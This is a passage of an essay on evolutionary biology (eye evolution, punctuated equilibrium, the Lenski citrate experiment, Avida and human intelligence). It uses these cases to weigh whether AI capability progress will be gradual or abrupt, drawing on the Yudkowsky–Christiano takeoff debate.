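| A sharp image | A lens, and a brain that can recognise objects | Hunt, flee, find mates, communicate |

Nilsson calculated how much light each task requires, and the order follows from those amounts. To track the cycle of day and night, a cell can collect light from all directions over a long time, so an ordinary flat membrane is enough even by moonlight. Steering by the direction of light requires faster responses to smaller differences, but a flat membrane is still enough by day in shallow water. Some flatworms have simple eyes of this kind.

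A coarse image needs far more light, because each cell receives light from only a small part of the scene. Narrowing a cell's field of view from a full half-sphere to a cone 25 degrees wide cuts its light by a factor of 42, and the cell also has to respond faster so that movement does not blur the image. Even full daylight would then be too dim for a cell with a flat membrane. Animals solve this by folding the membrane into many layers, each with its own opsins. A human rod cell has about 1,300 stacked discs.

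Stacking makes a cell 100 to 1,000 times more sensitive, but this only lets it narrow its view to about 10 degrees. For sharper vision the animal needs a lens, which can collect light over an area up to 100 million times larger than a single cell. Nilsson's calculations thus link each class to an innovation that makes it practical.

He calls this "task-punctuated" evolution, a name that recalls punctuated equilibrium, a theory about the pace of change in fossils. The anatomy can change smoothly while the list of possible tasks grows in steps. An animal that can sense only brightness cannot recognise prey at all, so it has no prey recognition for small changes to improve.

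The steps were probably less abrupt than they look in the table. The first image any animal saw may have been a bright area above a dark one. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* has eyes that together form a two-pixel image, and *Neuronal connectome of a sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation* proposes that such eyes came between sensing the direction of light and coarse vision.

The change from coarse to sharp vision looks harder, because sharper eyes alone don't make an animal a hunter. It also has to separate an object from the background, work out whether the object is food or a predator, and respond correctly. Nilsson (2022), in *The Evolution of Visual Roles*, admits that it is difficult to find a path by which these abilities could have evolved gradually rather than all at once. He suggests that animals first learned to recognise the pattern around a familiar shelter, which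 requires some of the same processing and is useful even with coarse vision. This is plausible, but has much less support than his calculations about light.

A more advanced eye is also not better for every animal. Nilsson, in *Visionary of the Quarter*, explains that sharper vision would have made some animals respond at the wrong distance or to the wrong things, which would have kept them away from the best places to live. In his view, eyes went from doing a few simple jobs well to doing many difficult jobs well, rather than "from poor to perfect". So resolution, the quantity in Nilsson and Pelger's model, is a good measure of progress only for animals that have a use for it.

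### A simulation of evolving eyes

Tiwary, Young and colleagues, including Nilsson, have since run a real simulation. In *What if eye...?* (2025), virtual animals evolved eyes while learning to use them. Each animal had a simple moving body and a neural network as its brain. In every generation, a program produced a set of eye designs and trained a new brain for each one through trial and error, with rewards for success. It then used the designs whose animals scored best to guide the next generation.

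All the animals started with one eye containing a single light sensor, and the researchers changed only the task. Animals that had to move quickly through a maze ended up with seven small eyes spread around the body, each with four sensors. Animals that had to tell food from similar-looking poison ended up with two forward-facing eyes of 225 sensors each. Changing the task alone produced very different eyes, which supports Nilsson's emphasis on behaviour.

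A second experiment tested the effect of lenses on the food task. At first only the size of the pupil could change. Pupils shrank until the eyes were almost pinholes, and performance levelled off because so little light came in. After 30 generations the researchers also let lenses evolve. Performance initially fell, because the early lenses had random shapes that scattered light. Over the next 20 generations the lenses became slightly convex, and after generation 50 the eyes developed proper lenses and wide pupils. By generation 130 the animals could find food reliably, while those without lenses found it only by chance.

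A graph of this experiment would show a long wait followed by a burst of progress, but the timing is weak evidence about nature because the researchers chose when to make lenses possible. More usefully, one kind of improvement ran out and another allowed progress to resume. Lenses also took tens of generations to provide a benefit, so even this important innovation brought no sudden jump.

The temporary fall also depends on the set-up. Nilsson and Pelger's lens begins as tissue that is barely denser than water, so it never scatters light the way a randomly shaped lens does. Nilsson suggests that this tissue may first have supported the cup or protected the light-sensitive cells from ultraviolet light.

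In a third experiment, the researchers varied the sharpness of the eyes and the size of the brain separately. A larger brain improved performance only up to a limit set by the eyes, so someone who tracked only brain size would have seen progress stop for no obvious reason. Telling food from poison required notably sharper eyes than moving through the maze.

The simulation is much simpler than real evolution. Its "genes" directly specify features such as the number of eyes, each animal has only one task, and the program searches for good designs more efficiently than natural selection does. It therefore cannot show how long eyes took to evolve, and the researchers do not claim that it does. But it shows that eyes can improve through variation and selection without anyone laying out the path in advance, a question Nilsson and Pelger's calculation left open.

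### Repeated origins and a late burst

Nilsson argues that vision evolved many times from simpler light sensing, through the same classes in the same order, with few exceptions. If so, the eye probably did not require an extraordinary accident. *Evolving eyes* (Fernald, 2004) reports image-forming eyes in six of about 33 animal phyla, the major groups such as molluscs and arthropods. Those six phyla contain about 96% of known animal species, though most of these are arthropods. Only vertebrates, arthropods, and cephalopods such as squid and octopuses have made full use of sharp vision.

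These origins are not completely independent, because the animals started with shared parts. They all sense light with opsins, an ability that has a single origin, and many also use the same genes to control how the eye develops. *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla* supports the view that eyes evolved several times in parallel from light-sensing cells inherited from a common ancestor.

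The single origin of opsins among animals is weak evidence that the opsin was an improbable step compared with the rest of the eye. Once animals had inherited a working opsin, a second version would have had to compete with it and would have brought little advantage. Bacteria and algae also have light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which are apparently unrelated to the animal ones.

The timing is harder to explain through small steps alone. *The Origin of the Vertebrate Eye* describes a scenario in which early animals had both main types of light-sensing cell more than 580 million years ago. Large eyes, fast predators and protective armour appear in the fossil record around 540 million years ago, during the Cambrian explosion, along with the ancestors of most modern animal groups. If both dates are right, the cells existed at least 40 million years before the Cambrian explosion. That is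 about a hundred times as long as Nilsson and Pelger's estimate of the time needed to reshape the eye, so reshaping cannot explain the delay.

Nilsson thinks sharp vision probably drove much of the Cambrian explosion. Once some animals could hunt by sight, their prey needed better eyes, faster bodies, armour or deeper burrows, and the predators then had to improve as well. This could explain why change was so fast once it began. He also stresses that eyes, brains and mobile bodies had to evolve together for sharper vision to be of any use, since a small, soft, slow animal gains little from seeing prey it can't catch.

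The parts outside the eye may therefore have caused most of the delay. But the cause of the Cambrian explosion is still uncertain, and The Week's *The eyes of the animal kingdom* presents flexible, detailed vision as only one possibility.

### A detour in the history of vertebrate eyes

Nilsson, Tom Baden of the University of Sussex and their colleagues proposed in *Current Biology* in February 2026 that the ancestors of vertebrates may have lost their paired eyes and later evolved new ones from a different organ. An earlier preprint, *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry*, sets out the main argument.

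The proposal starts from the odd fact that the vertebrate retina contains descendants of both main types of animal light-sensing cell. The two types differ in how they fold their membranes and in which opsins they use. Most invertebrates use one type in the eyes on the sides of the head and the other in light sensors in the middle of the head. Our rods and cones belong to the type found in the middle of the head, and some of the nerve cells that process their signals belong to the type found in invertebrate eyes.

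According to The New York Times, the scenario begins about 560 million years ago with an animal that lived mostly buried in the sea floor and filtered food from the water. It had little need for paired eyes, which its ancestors had lost, but it kept a single light-sensitive patch on top of its head. The patch set its body clock and helped it judge how far to stick out of its burrow.

Some of its descendants began to swim and needed to know which way was up. A cup that could sense the direction of light developed on each side of the patch. Later the cups moved to the sides of the head and became the retinas of the first fish. The rest of the patch became the pineal gland, which still senses light directly in many fish, frogs and lizards and helps control sleep in humans.

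The University of Sussex's announcement, *Sussex research shows humans descended from one-eyed 'Cyclops'* (Sutton, 2026), calls this a discovery and puts the ancestor at about 600 million years ago. "Proposal" is a better word, since Ars Technica's *Why are vertebrate eyes so different from those of other animals?* (2026) describes the work as a theoretical synthesis. Karthik Shekhar, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley who did not take part, told The New York Times that "the jury is still out". He suggests comparing pineal and retinal cells in many species, since a shared origin should have left deep molecular similarities. Baden's team has begun to do this in zebrafish.

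*Cis-regulatory basis of sister cell type divergence in the vertebrate retina* had already suggested that the eyes on the sides of the head reused genes from an eye in the middle.

Recent fossil evidence suggests that some of the earliest known vertebrates, from 518 million years ago, had a second pair of eyes on top of the head, with lenses and retinas. Nilsson speculates that a duplication of the entire genome may have supplied the genes for them, though nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, a single very large genetic change contributed to a new pair of organs, but selection would still have had to shape them.

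If the proposal is right, vision in our own lineage declined and then recovered. The recovery would have been steep because the new eyes reused cells and circuits that had served another purpose. The best vision in any animal might have shown neither the decline nor the steep recovery, since other lineages kept their paired eyes. Each stage in our lineage could still have been useful at the time, as Darwin's argument requires.

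### Three readings and what they mean for AI

People who expect gradual AI progress usually cite the eye as an example of something that evolved entirely through small, useful steps. Nilsson and Pelger's calculation makes this very plausible for the eye's shape. Every kind of simpler eye exists in living animals, which makes the proposed order of the stages plausible too. The evidence is weaker for the opsin and its signal chain, whose early steps have left few traces.

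If this reading is correct, the complexity of human intelligence is not by itself a reason to expect a leap in AI. AI developers still may not advance in small useful steps, since they can build and keep parts that have no use yet. Gradual progress could also be fast. The path from flat patch to focused eye takes less than a thousandth of the time since the Cambrian, so even a gradual change could look instantaneous in a record with widely spaced dates.

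The Cambrian evidence instead fits a long wait followed by a burst. Early animals seem to have had the basic mechanism for tens of millions of years before sharp vision spread. An AI method could likewise stay unimpressive for a long time until something else became available, such as cheaper computing or a market for the results. Little progress after a discovery would then be poor evidence that the discovery was unimportant.

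This reading gives little support to the idea that finding a basic mechanism brings an immediate jump, because the eye's burst came so long after its basic mechanism. It also doesn't require any large single step, since predators and prey could have driven each other forward through many small ones. And it doesn't show whether AI's burst is still to come, under way or nearly over. That depends on the other things the method needs, and the history of the eye provides no information about them.

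The reading that fits the most evidence is that the eye's form changed smoothly while its function advanced in steps. This explains how Nilsson and Pelger can find a continuous path even though animals fall into recognisable classes, and why sharp vision could have had such large effects even though it was only a further gradual improvement. For AI, it would mean that a score such as a language model's error in predicting text might improve steadily while new tasks became possible at particular levels. Gwern argued something close to this about GPT-3, and it is compatible with the steady trend Barnett saw in the same model's test scores.

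Steps of this kind can be predictable. Nilsson could calculate which tasks an eye can support because he knew how much light each one requires. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how low a language model's prediction error must be before it can do a given job, so they may see the trend in error clearly and still not know which abilities the next few points of improvement will bring. But a new function can also start out weak. The two-pixel eye of a worm larva provides very weak vision, yet it already steers the animal. If AI abilities develop in the same way, weak versions should appear before strong ones, and people who test for them will have some warning.

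## Evolution in fossils and in the laboratory

The argument that the eye evolved gradually rests mostly on calculation and on comparisons between living animals. Fossils record what happened over long periods, though with many gaps. Experiments on fast-breeding organisms cover far less time, but researchers can watch each step and repeat it.

### Punctuated equilibrium

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that a typical species appears in the fossil record, stays much the same for millions of years and then disappears, rather than changing slowly and steadily as most of their colleagues expected. They concluded that most change in body form happens in short periods around the time one species splits into two, and called this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

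Their explanation relied on ordinary natural selection and did not need giant mutations. A small population at the edge of a species' range becomes isolated and adapts to local conditions. Because it is small, it can change quickly and leaves few fossils. If the new species later spreads, its first fossils elsewhere already look different from those of its ancestor.

"Short" here means short in geological time. If a layer of rock covers 50,000 years, an animal with one generation a year passes through 50,000 generations within it. At the slow rate in Nilsson and Pelger's eye calculation, 0.005% per generation, a structure could grow to twelve times its size in that time. Fossils from just below and just above the layer would seem to show a jump, even though every animal closely resembled its parents.

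Gaps in the fossil record can also make steady change look like a jump. Suppose a snail's shell lengthens evenly from 10 to 20 millimetres over a million years, but the rocks at one site preserve only the first and last 100,000 years. Collectors will find shells of 10 to 11 millimetres and shells of 19 to 20, but none in between. But a gap can't make a changing species look stable through a long, well-preserved series of layers. Gaps therefore cast more doubt on the sudden changes in Eldredge and Gould's account than on the long periods of stability.

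De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, also note that measured rates of evolution are typically lower over longer intervals. Simple averaging could produce this effect. If a tooth grows by 1 millimetre in 1,000 years and then stays the same for 999,000, its average rate over the full million years is a thousandth of its rate over the first thousand. Comparing one good year in a technology with the average of several decades could mislead for the same reason.

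Even a real, abrupt shift may not need a special process. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, found that large shifts in mammals fit a biased random walk, a series of random steps that go one way slightly more often than the other. For example, a trait that takes 10,000 steps of 0.1%, 55% of them upward, ends up about 2.7 times as large.

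Pagel and his colleagues also looked for moments when a group of mammals became able to vary more widely in a trait. These increases greatly outnumbered decreases and rarely coincided with a shift in the trait itself. They resemble trend breaks more than discontinuities, because the trait need not change immediately, but later descendants can diverge faster.

### Bursts at branching points

If change is concentrated where species split, two species that separated recently should already differ a good deal. If it builds up evenly, they should hardly differ at all. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, used this difference to test for bursts. Methods for reconstructing family trees usually assume that change accumulates along each branch as time passes. Their model adds a second term:

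change along a branch = (rate × time) + burst

The gradual part grows with the length of the branch, while the burst comes from the split and doesn't depend on length. The rate of gradual change and the size of the burst can both differ between branches. The model also estimates how many splits are missing from the tree because one of the two descendants died out or wasn't sampled, and each hidden split can add its own burst.

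The team first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the answer. With 500 characters per species, it identified the correct model in 150 of 200 tests and gave no clear result in the other 50. They then applied it to three large sets of real data, and in all three the model with bursts fitted far better than the gradual one.

| Data | Size | Share of change at splits |
|---|---|---|
| Cephalopods (squid, octopuses and relatives) | 153 body traits in 27 living and 52 fossil forms | 99% |
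| Enzymes that cells need to read the genetic code | 494 positions in 142 proteins | 27% |
| Indo-European languages | 4,990 sets of related words in 161 languages | 24% |

In the cephalopods, an average split changed about 7 of the 153 traits. Gradual change alone would have altered fewer than 2 of them in 500 million years.

The 99% probably overstates how sudden the evolution was. Douglas and colleagues point out that some traits change together, such as whether an animal has a shell and what shape the shell is, so one change can count several times. They also identify a large burst in the nautilus lineage as a false positive, because the living animal looks like its ancient fossil relatives. Palaeontologists recognise fossil species mainly by their form, so they can easily miss a split that left the form unchanged. A burst in the model can also last many generations, as long as it is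 short compared with the branches of the tree.

The pattern is not universal either. Of the 11 standard sets of DNA data the team also tested, five favoured bursts, three favoured purely gradual change and three were unclear. These results do not support the claim that rapid change "almost always coincides with the branching of new species". *Octopus, squid study yields new evidence on evolution*, an announcement from New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, presents the study as confirmation of that claim.

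Eldredge and Gould were writing about the bodies of fossil species, and long stability was half of their theory. The model from Douglas and his colleagues doesn't require stability, because gradual change can continue between splits. Gradual change accounted for about three quarters of all change in the proteins and the languages. The model covers changes that cause a split as well as changes that follow one. Douglas and his colleagues prefer the term "saltative branching", from the Latin for leaping, but their results concern when changes happened and give little information about how large any single step was.

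### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. The experiment was designed to investigate historical contingency, or how far chance events in a population's past determine what it can later become (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008, *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*). Each day the researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose. The bacteria grow a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compare the bacteria with their descendants or to restart evolution from that point.

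In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that average cell size in one of the populations had increased in distinct steps, with flat periods in between. The way a useful mutation spreads can produce such steps. Suppose a mutant starts as one cell in a million and gains 10% on its competitors each generation. It needs about 97 generations to reach 1% of the population, and until then the average barely moves. It then takes about as long to go from 1% to 99%. If the next useful mutation takes several hundred generations to appear, a graph of the average will look like a staircase, even if each mutation has a modest effect.

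Fitness in the same experiment looks much smoother. Researchers measure it by letting evolved bacteria compete with their revived ancestor. Michael Wiser and colleagues reported in 2013 that average fitness rose smoothly over 50,000 generations, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, without levelling off. Part of this smoothness comes from averaging. If each of twelve populations takes a single 12-point step at a different time, their average rises in twelve steps of 1 point. The steps also shrink over time. Turner, Blount and colleagues reported in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) that mutations with large benefits became rarer as the populations adapted.

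### The late arrival of citrate use

The liquid also contains citrate, a potential food, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. *E. coli* normally can't live on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, one population evolved the ability to do so. After 30 years, it was still the only one of the twelve populations that had, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

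Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, read the DNA of 29 bacteria from this population and divided its history into three stages: preparation, first appearance and refinement. (Their terms are potentiation, actualization and refinement.)

The evidence for preparation comes from an experiment in which the researchers restarted evolution from 270 bacteria taken from different generations. Thirteen of them produced citrate users again, and all thirteen came from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently made the new ability easier to reach. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that at least one of these mutations improved growth on acetate and later helped the first weak citrate users survive. Turner and colleagues add that access to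 citrate seems to have been harmful before the bacteria adapted to acetate and slightly beneficial afterwards. Adapting to acetate had apparently removed a fitness valley.

The ability first appeared through a copying error. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is off when oxygen is present. The error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, which put one copy of the gene next to a switch that stays on in oxygen. Both the gene and the switch already existed, so this is another case of reuse.

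At first the new ability was almost useless. When Blount and his colleagues inserted one copy of the new arrangement into a prepared bacterium, its descendants started to grow on citrate only after more than 60 hours without glucose, whereas bacteria in the long-term experiment get fresh glucose every 24 hours. The change still gave them an advantage of about 1% over otherwise identical bacteria.

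The bacteria got better at using citrate within about 1,500 generations, or seven and a half months of daily transfers. They acquired more copies of the rearranged gene, as many as nine in one case. When the researchers put many copies into a prepared bacterium, it grew on citrate about as well as citrate users that had evolved naturally by generation 33,000. By then citrate users were becoming dominant, and the population grew several-fold because it had much more food. The original ancestor grew poorly and irregularly with the same number of copies, so the preparation still mattered after the gene was on.

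The copying error provided the basic mechanism, but the large rise in numbers came from the burst of improvements after it. A test for citrate use at generation 31,500 would have given some warning. But this precursor had very little of the later effect, so it fits Yudkowsky's view of precursors better than Christiano's.

### Why it took so long

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, suspected that the daily transfers caused the 15-year wait, which would otherwise suggest a very improbable discovery. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as its only food, or with enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations and then only citrate for the rest of the week. Citrate use evolved independently 46 times. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and refinements appeared within 100. In a liquid equivalent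 to Lenski's, even his original strain produced a citrate user after 63 days.

The 60-hour delay that Blount and his colleagues measured helps explain the difference. A cell that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate gains a lot if it has a week, but very little if glucose arrives every day. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, also attribute the delay to such intermittent selection rather than to historical contingency.

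In a reply on Lenski's blog, Blount and Lenski rejected both the argument from speed and the criticism of historical contingency, according to the biology blog Sandwalk (2016). Minnich and Hovde (2025) write in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that Lenski and others consider the fast results irrelevant to how citrate use arose in the long-term experiment. In 2023, Turner, Blount, Lenski and a colleague still described the ability to use citrate as historically contingent.

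Minnich and Hovde also argue that two genetic changes were enough, with no other preparation. Lenski's strain has a broken gene that keeps it from recovering succinate, a substance the cell gives up in exchange for citrate. They estimate that the chance of turning on the citrate gene is about 1 in 100,000, and that the chance of a mutation that gets around the broken gene is about 1 in a billion. The chance of both is then about 1 in 100 trillion, and roughly 100 trillion cells had lived by generation 33,000.

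Multiplying the two chances is right only if both changes have to appear together. The first was slightly useful by itself in a prepared bacterium, so it could spread before the second appeared, as in the step-by-step search for five parts. The second change also seems less important than Minnich and Hovde assume. Blount and his colleagues found it in only one of the two citrate users they sequenced from generation 33,000, and the one without it grew better on citrate.

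The two sets of experiments are compatible. The restarts compared bacteria from different generations under the same conditions, so the later generations must have carried some helpful mutations. The 2016 experiments show that bacteria don't need such a long history when selection for citrate use is strong and lasting. The long wait therefore had more to do with how little advantage a weak ability to use citrate gave under the daily routine than with how rare the discovery was. An ability that AI systems have lacked for years could likewise be close if nobody has had much reason to develop its weaker forms.

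### An experiment on intermediate stages

To test directly whether intermediate stages need to be useful, researchers have to remove the stages' benefits and keep everything else the same. This is hard with bacteria but easy with computer programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a system in which each "organism" is a short program that copies itself. Random errors replace, add or delete instructions, and each new copy takes the place of another program, so the population stays at 3,600. Programs need energy to run, and those with more energy copy themselves faster.

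A program could earn extra energy by performing any of nine logical operations on strings of ones and zeros. The simplest multiplied its energy by 2, and the hardest, EQU, by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which gives a 0 only if both inputs are 1, and EQU needs at least five of these in the right arrangement. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The ancestral program had 50 instructions and could copy itself, but it could not perform any of the nine operations.

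| Operations that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the first row. There are about 10 to the 70th power possible programs of 50 instructions, so a search without intermediate rewards has almost no chance of succeeding.

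No particular stage was essential. The researchers tried every way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler operations, with ten populations for each, and in every case at least one of the ten evolved EQU. The difference between 46% and 34% is small enough that it could be due to chance. Having some useful stages mattered, but many different sets of them worked.

In 19 of the 23 successful populations, a single mutation produced EQU, and in the other four it took two at once. But these final mutations built on many earlier changes. In one population studied in detail, EQU appeared after 110 steps in the line of descent that led to it. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler operations.

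This looks very much like the "missing gear" that Yudkowsky said could not literally occur in evolution. It could occur here because most of the parts already existed and served other functions.

Of the 111 steps up to and including the appearance of EQU, 45 helped, 48 made no difference and 18 did harm. The step just before EQU stopped the program from earning energy by performing NAND and cut its expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever had this version of the code, and one of them then underwent the mutation that produced EQU, which took a good deal of luck. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. In two other populations, the first program to perform EQU also depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

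Lenski and his colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex task that could grow out of simpler, rewarded ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a fair answer for biology, but it leaves open how often the real world provides such rewards. The experiment is also limited as evidence about AI, because engineers can keep pieces that are not yet rewarded, and the populations in the last row could not. Those populations all failed, which shows how much a search depends on some feedback along the way, though that feedback does not have to come from customers.

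### One history, several curves

The same evolutionary process can look stepped or smooth depending on the trait, how often researchers measure it and what they average. In the population that evolved citrate use, the number of mutations per genome rose almost in a straight line for more than 30,000 generations. The ability to grow on citrate, by contrast, appeared as a step, and the number of cells later rose several-fold. After that, a mutation damaged DNA repair in the citrate users and they began to accumulate mutations much faster, so the mutation count also broke from its earlier trend.

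Among the samples taken every 500 generations, three contain weak citrate users from before the rise in numbers. If samples were taken only every 5,000 generations, the one at generation 30,000 would contain no citrate users, and the next, at 35,000, would be dominated by them. Averaging across populations can also hide the rise. If it was fourfold and all twelve populations started out equal, the largest grew by 300%, but the average grew by only 25%.

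How large a jump looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. Rewards in Avida multiply, so a program that performs all nine operations has its energy doubled 25 times, to about 34 million times the basic amount. If EQU comes last, it adds 97% of that energy but only 5 of the 25 doublings.

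## The rise of human abilities as a single case

Unlike the eye, human intelligence arose only once, and every species between us and our ape-like ancestors is extinct. Even so, people who expect jumps in AI rely on it more than on any other example from biology. Their argument has four steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms.
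2. Their brains are broadly alike.
3. Their achievements differ enormously, since people have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees make simple tools from sticks.
4. A small change near the human level can therefore bring an enormous gain, and AI may go through something similar.

### How small the change was

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the human brain as a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. It is about four times as large, with a bigger prefrontal cortex (the area behind the forehead) and probably many small adjustments, but nearly the same overall anatomy. He compares chimpanzee intelligence to a cake and human intelligence to the icing, which should not be hard for anyone who can make the cake. He would therefore be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, and then another 90 to reach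 the level of modern humans.

This assumes that AI developers build something like the mechanism behind human intelligence. Yudkowsky admits that they might instead build AI that matches *Homo erectus* on most tasks using methods that don't extend to what modern humans do, much as chess programs play chess using methods that don't extend to most other tasks. He thinks this is unlikely.

The word "small" also needs care. At 20 years a generation, five million years is 250,000 generations. Even at the slow rate in Nilsson and Pelger's calculation, that is enough for about two thirds of the path from a flat patch of cells to a focused eye. A formula that Yudkowsky uses gives another estimate. The time a helpful mutation takes to spread through a population is roughly

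generations = 2 × ln(N) / s

where N is the number of individuals and s is the advantage the mutation gives. With 500,000 individuals and an advantage of 3%, the answer is 875 generations. If each improvement became useful only after the previous one had spread, about 285 could follow one another in the time available, and unrelated improvements could spread alongside them. The real number in any such sequence must be lower, because each new mutation has to turn up first and most helpful ones die out early. Still, there was room for a great many changes. The difference between the two brains is small only in comparison with everything they share.

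The brain itself doesn't seem to have jumped either. Yudkowsky describes the growth in brain size as steady or moderately accelerating, and he uses it to argue that improvements did not become less and less worthwhile. The human brain takes about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little use, a mutation that let the brain do the same work on 19% should have led brains to shrink and save the energy. They grew instead, so better thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. This is a good argument against the idea that progress has to slow down near the human level, but it doesn't support a discontinuity, because a gradualist would expect steady growth.

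### Cascades

Yudkowsky's own explanation of how humans pulled ahead, in his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, involves many steps. He proposes a cascade that never started in chimpanzees, in which each improvement made the next one easier to reach. He guesses that getting better at modelling one another helped our ancestors model themselves, which helped make language possible. Language then led to politics, which rewarded people for outwitting their rivals, and eventually people came to prefer witty mates. He adds "or something", because the fossils don't show what happened in what order.

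"We fell up the stairs, you might say," he writes. Natural selection need not have sped up, because each step happened to have another good step within reach. He sees the same pattern in later history. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing, while surplus food supported cities and full-time specialists.

A cascade is a burst of steps that can look like a discontinuity in a record with widely spaced dates, even if no single step was large. It also fits Yudkowsky's concession that no missing gear can literally have held up evolution, since every ancestor's brain already worked.

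The last part to evolve could still have had a large effect. In the Avida experiment, a single mutation usually completed the hardest operation by using code that already performed simpler ones. Language might likewise have combined abilities that apes already used for other purposes. This weaker version of the missing-part view is consistent with evolutionary theory.

### What evolution was selecting for

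Christiano accepts that humans gained abilities quickly but doubts that AI will do the same. In the central passage, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* by AI researcher Richard Ngo, he says a chimpanzee's task is "largely independent of the abilities that give humans such a huge fitness advantage". Chimpanzees survive by finding food and getting on with other chimpanzees, and there was little selection for designing technology or storing up knowledge. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at both, but selection would have done little to favor those changes. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they should adopt such changes as soon as the changes help a little.

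This argument relies on a general claim that a process improves smoothly at what it selects for, while its results on other measures can change abruptly. Graphics cards, for example, improved steadily at running video games, but their value for training neural networks rose much more suddenly.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains were good enough for nuclear engineering. He concludes that in some parts of the space of possible designs "you move a bump and get a lump of capability", whatever the designer was aiming at. He also complains that Christiano offers no worked-out account of how effort turns into ability, only a presumption that progress is smooth unless shown otherwise. But he grants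 that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim directly at general ability. He thought GPT-3 was already more general, in a shallow way, than an animal at a similar stage of mental evolution.

Yudkowsky is right that which designs are possible doesn't depend on what evolution happened to favour. But how people will reach a powerful design depends on whether useful weaker versions exist and whether anyone will look for them.

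### Whether developers could miss something simple

Ngo's essay examines both halves of Christiano's reply. He gives about a 50% chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected all along for culture, meaning the knowledge and skills that individuals learn from one another. He gives about a 30% chance that developers will keep pursuing everything that makes AI more capable. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is about 15%. Even so, his expectations shifted only slightly towards a very fast change, because he considers these arguments speculative and thinks many other factors matter.

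On the first question, Ngo considers why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gives a 45% chance that more culture would have helped them but didn't evolve. Language, for example, may have failed to evolve because it is useless to a speaker without a listener, and the listener risks being deceived. He gives a 40% chance that culture isn't very useful until a species is nearly human in other ways, and a 15% chance that it requires complicated adaptations.

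The second of these would make the jump a feature of culture itself. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the first failure comes on average at copy 1/(1 − p), which is the 10th copy at 90% accuracy, the 20th at 95% and the 100th at 99%. A small improvement in learning could therefore make skills last much longer. But this increase is continuous, and some skills are much easier to copy than others. A species might pass on how to crack nuts long before it could pass on how to build a boat, so the number of skills it maintains could still grow gradually.

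On the second question, Ngo points out that researchers have missed important ideas before. The field of AI dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

Such an oversight would matter more if computing power kept growing in the meantime. Suppose the benefit of a method is proportional to the computing power behind it, which grows fourfold every year. A team that finds the method five years late gets about a thousand times the benefit it would have had at the start. If more computing power can instead make up for a missing idea, its growth makes progress smoother. Ngo leans towards thinking that insights now mostly multiply the value of computing power.

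The example of neural networks comes from a time when far fewer people worked on AI and far less money depended on it. Today, a useful method that is cheap to test is much less likely to go unnoticed for long. A method that is useful only at enormous scale could still be overlooked, since few people can afford to try it.

### Knowledge that outlives its owner

Another explanation is that human brains improved gradually and the sudden change was in how much of their knowledge was passed on. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues this against people who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in AI ability across many fields. He says that in most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies and only genes pass information to the next generation, while humans also pass on some of what they learn.

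He estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them. This assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. The figure is very rough, because nobody knows how to compare an adjustment in a brain with a generation of natural selection. But even if it is a thousand times too high, culture is still a hundred times faster.

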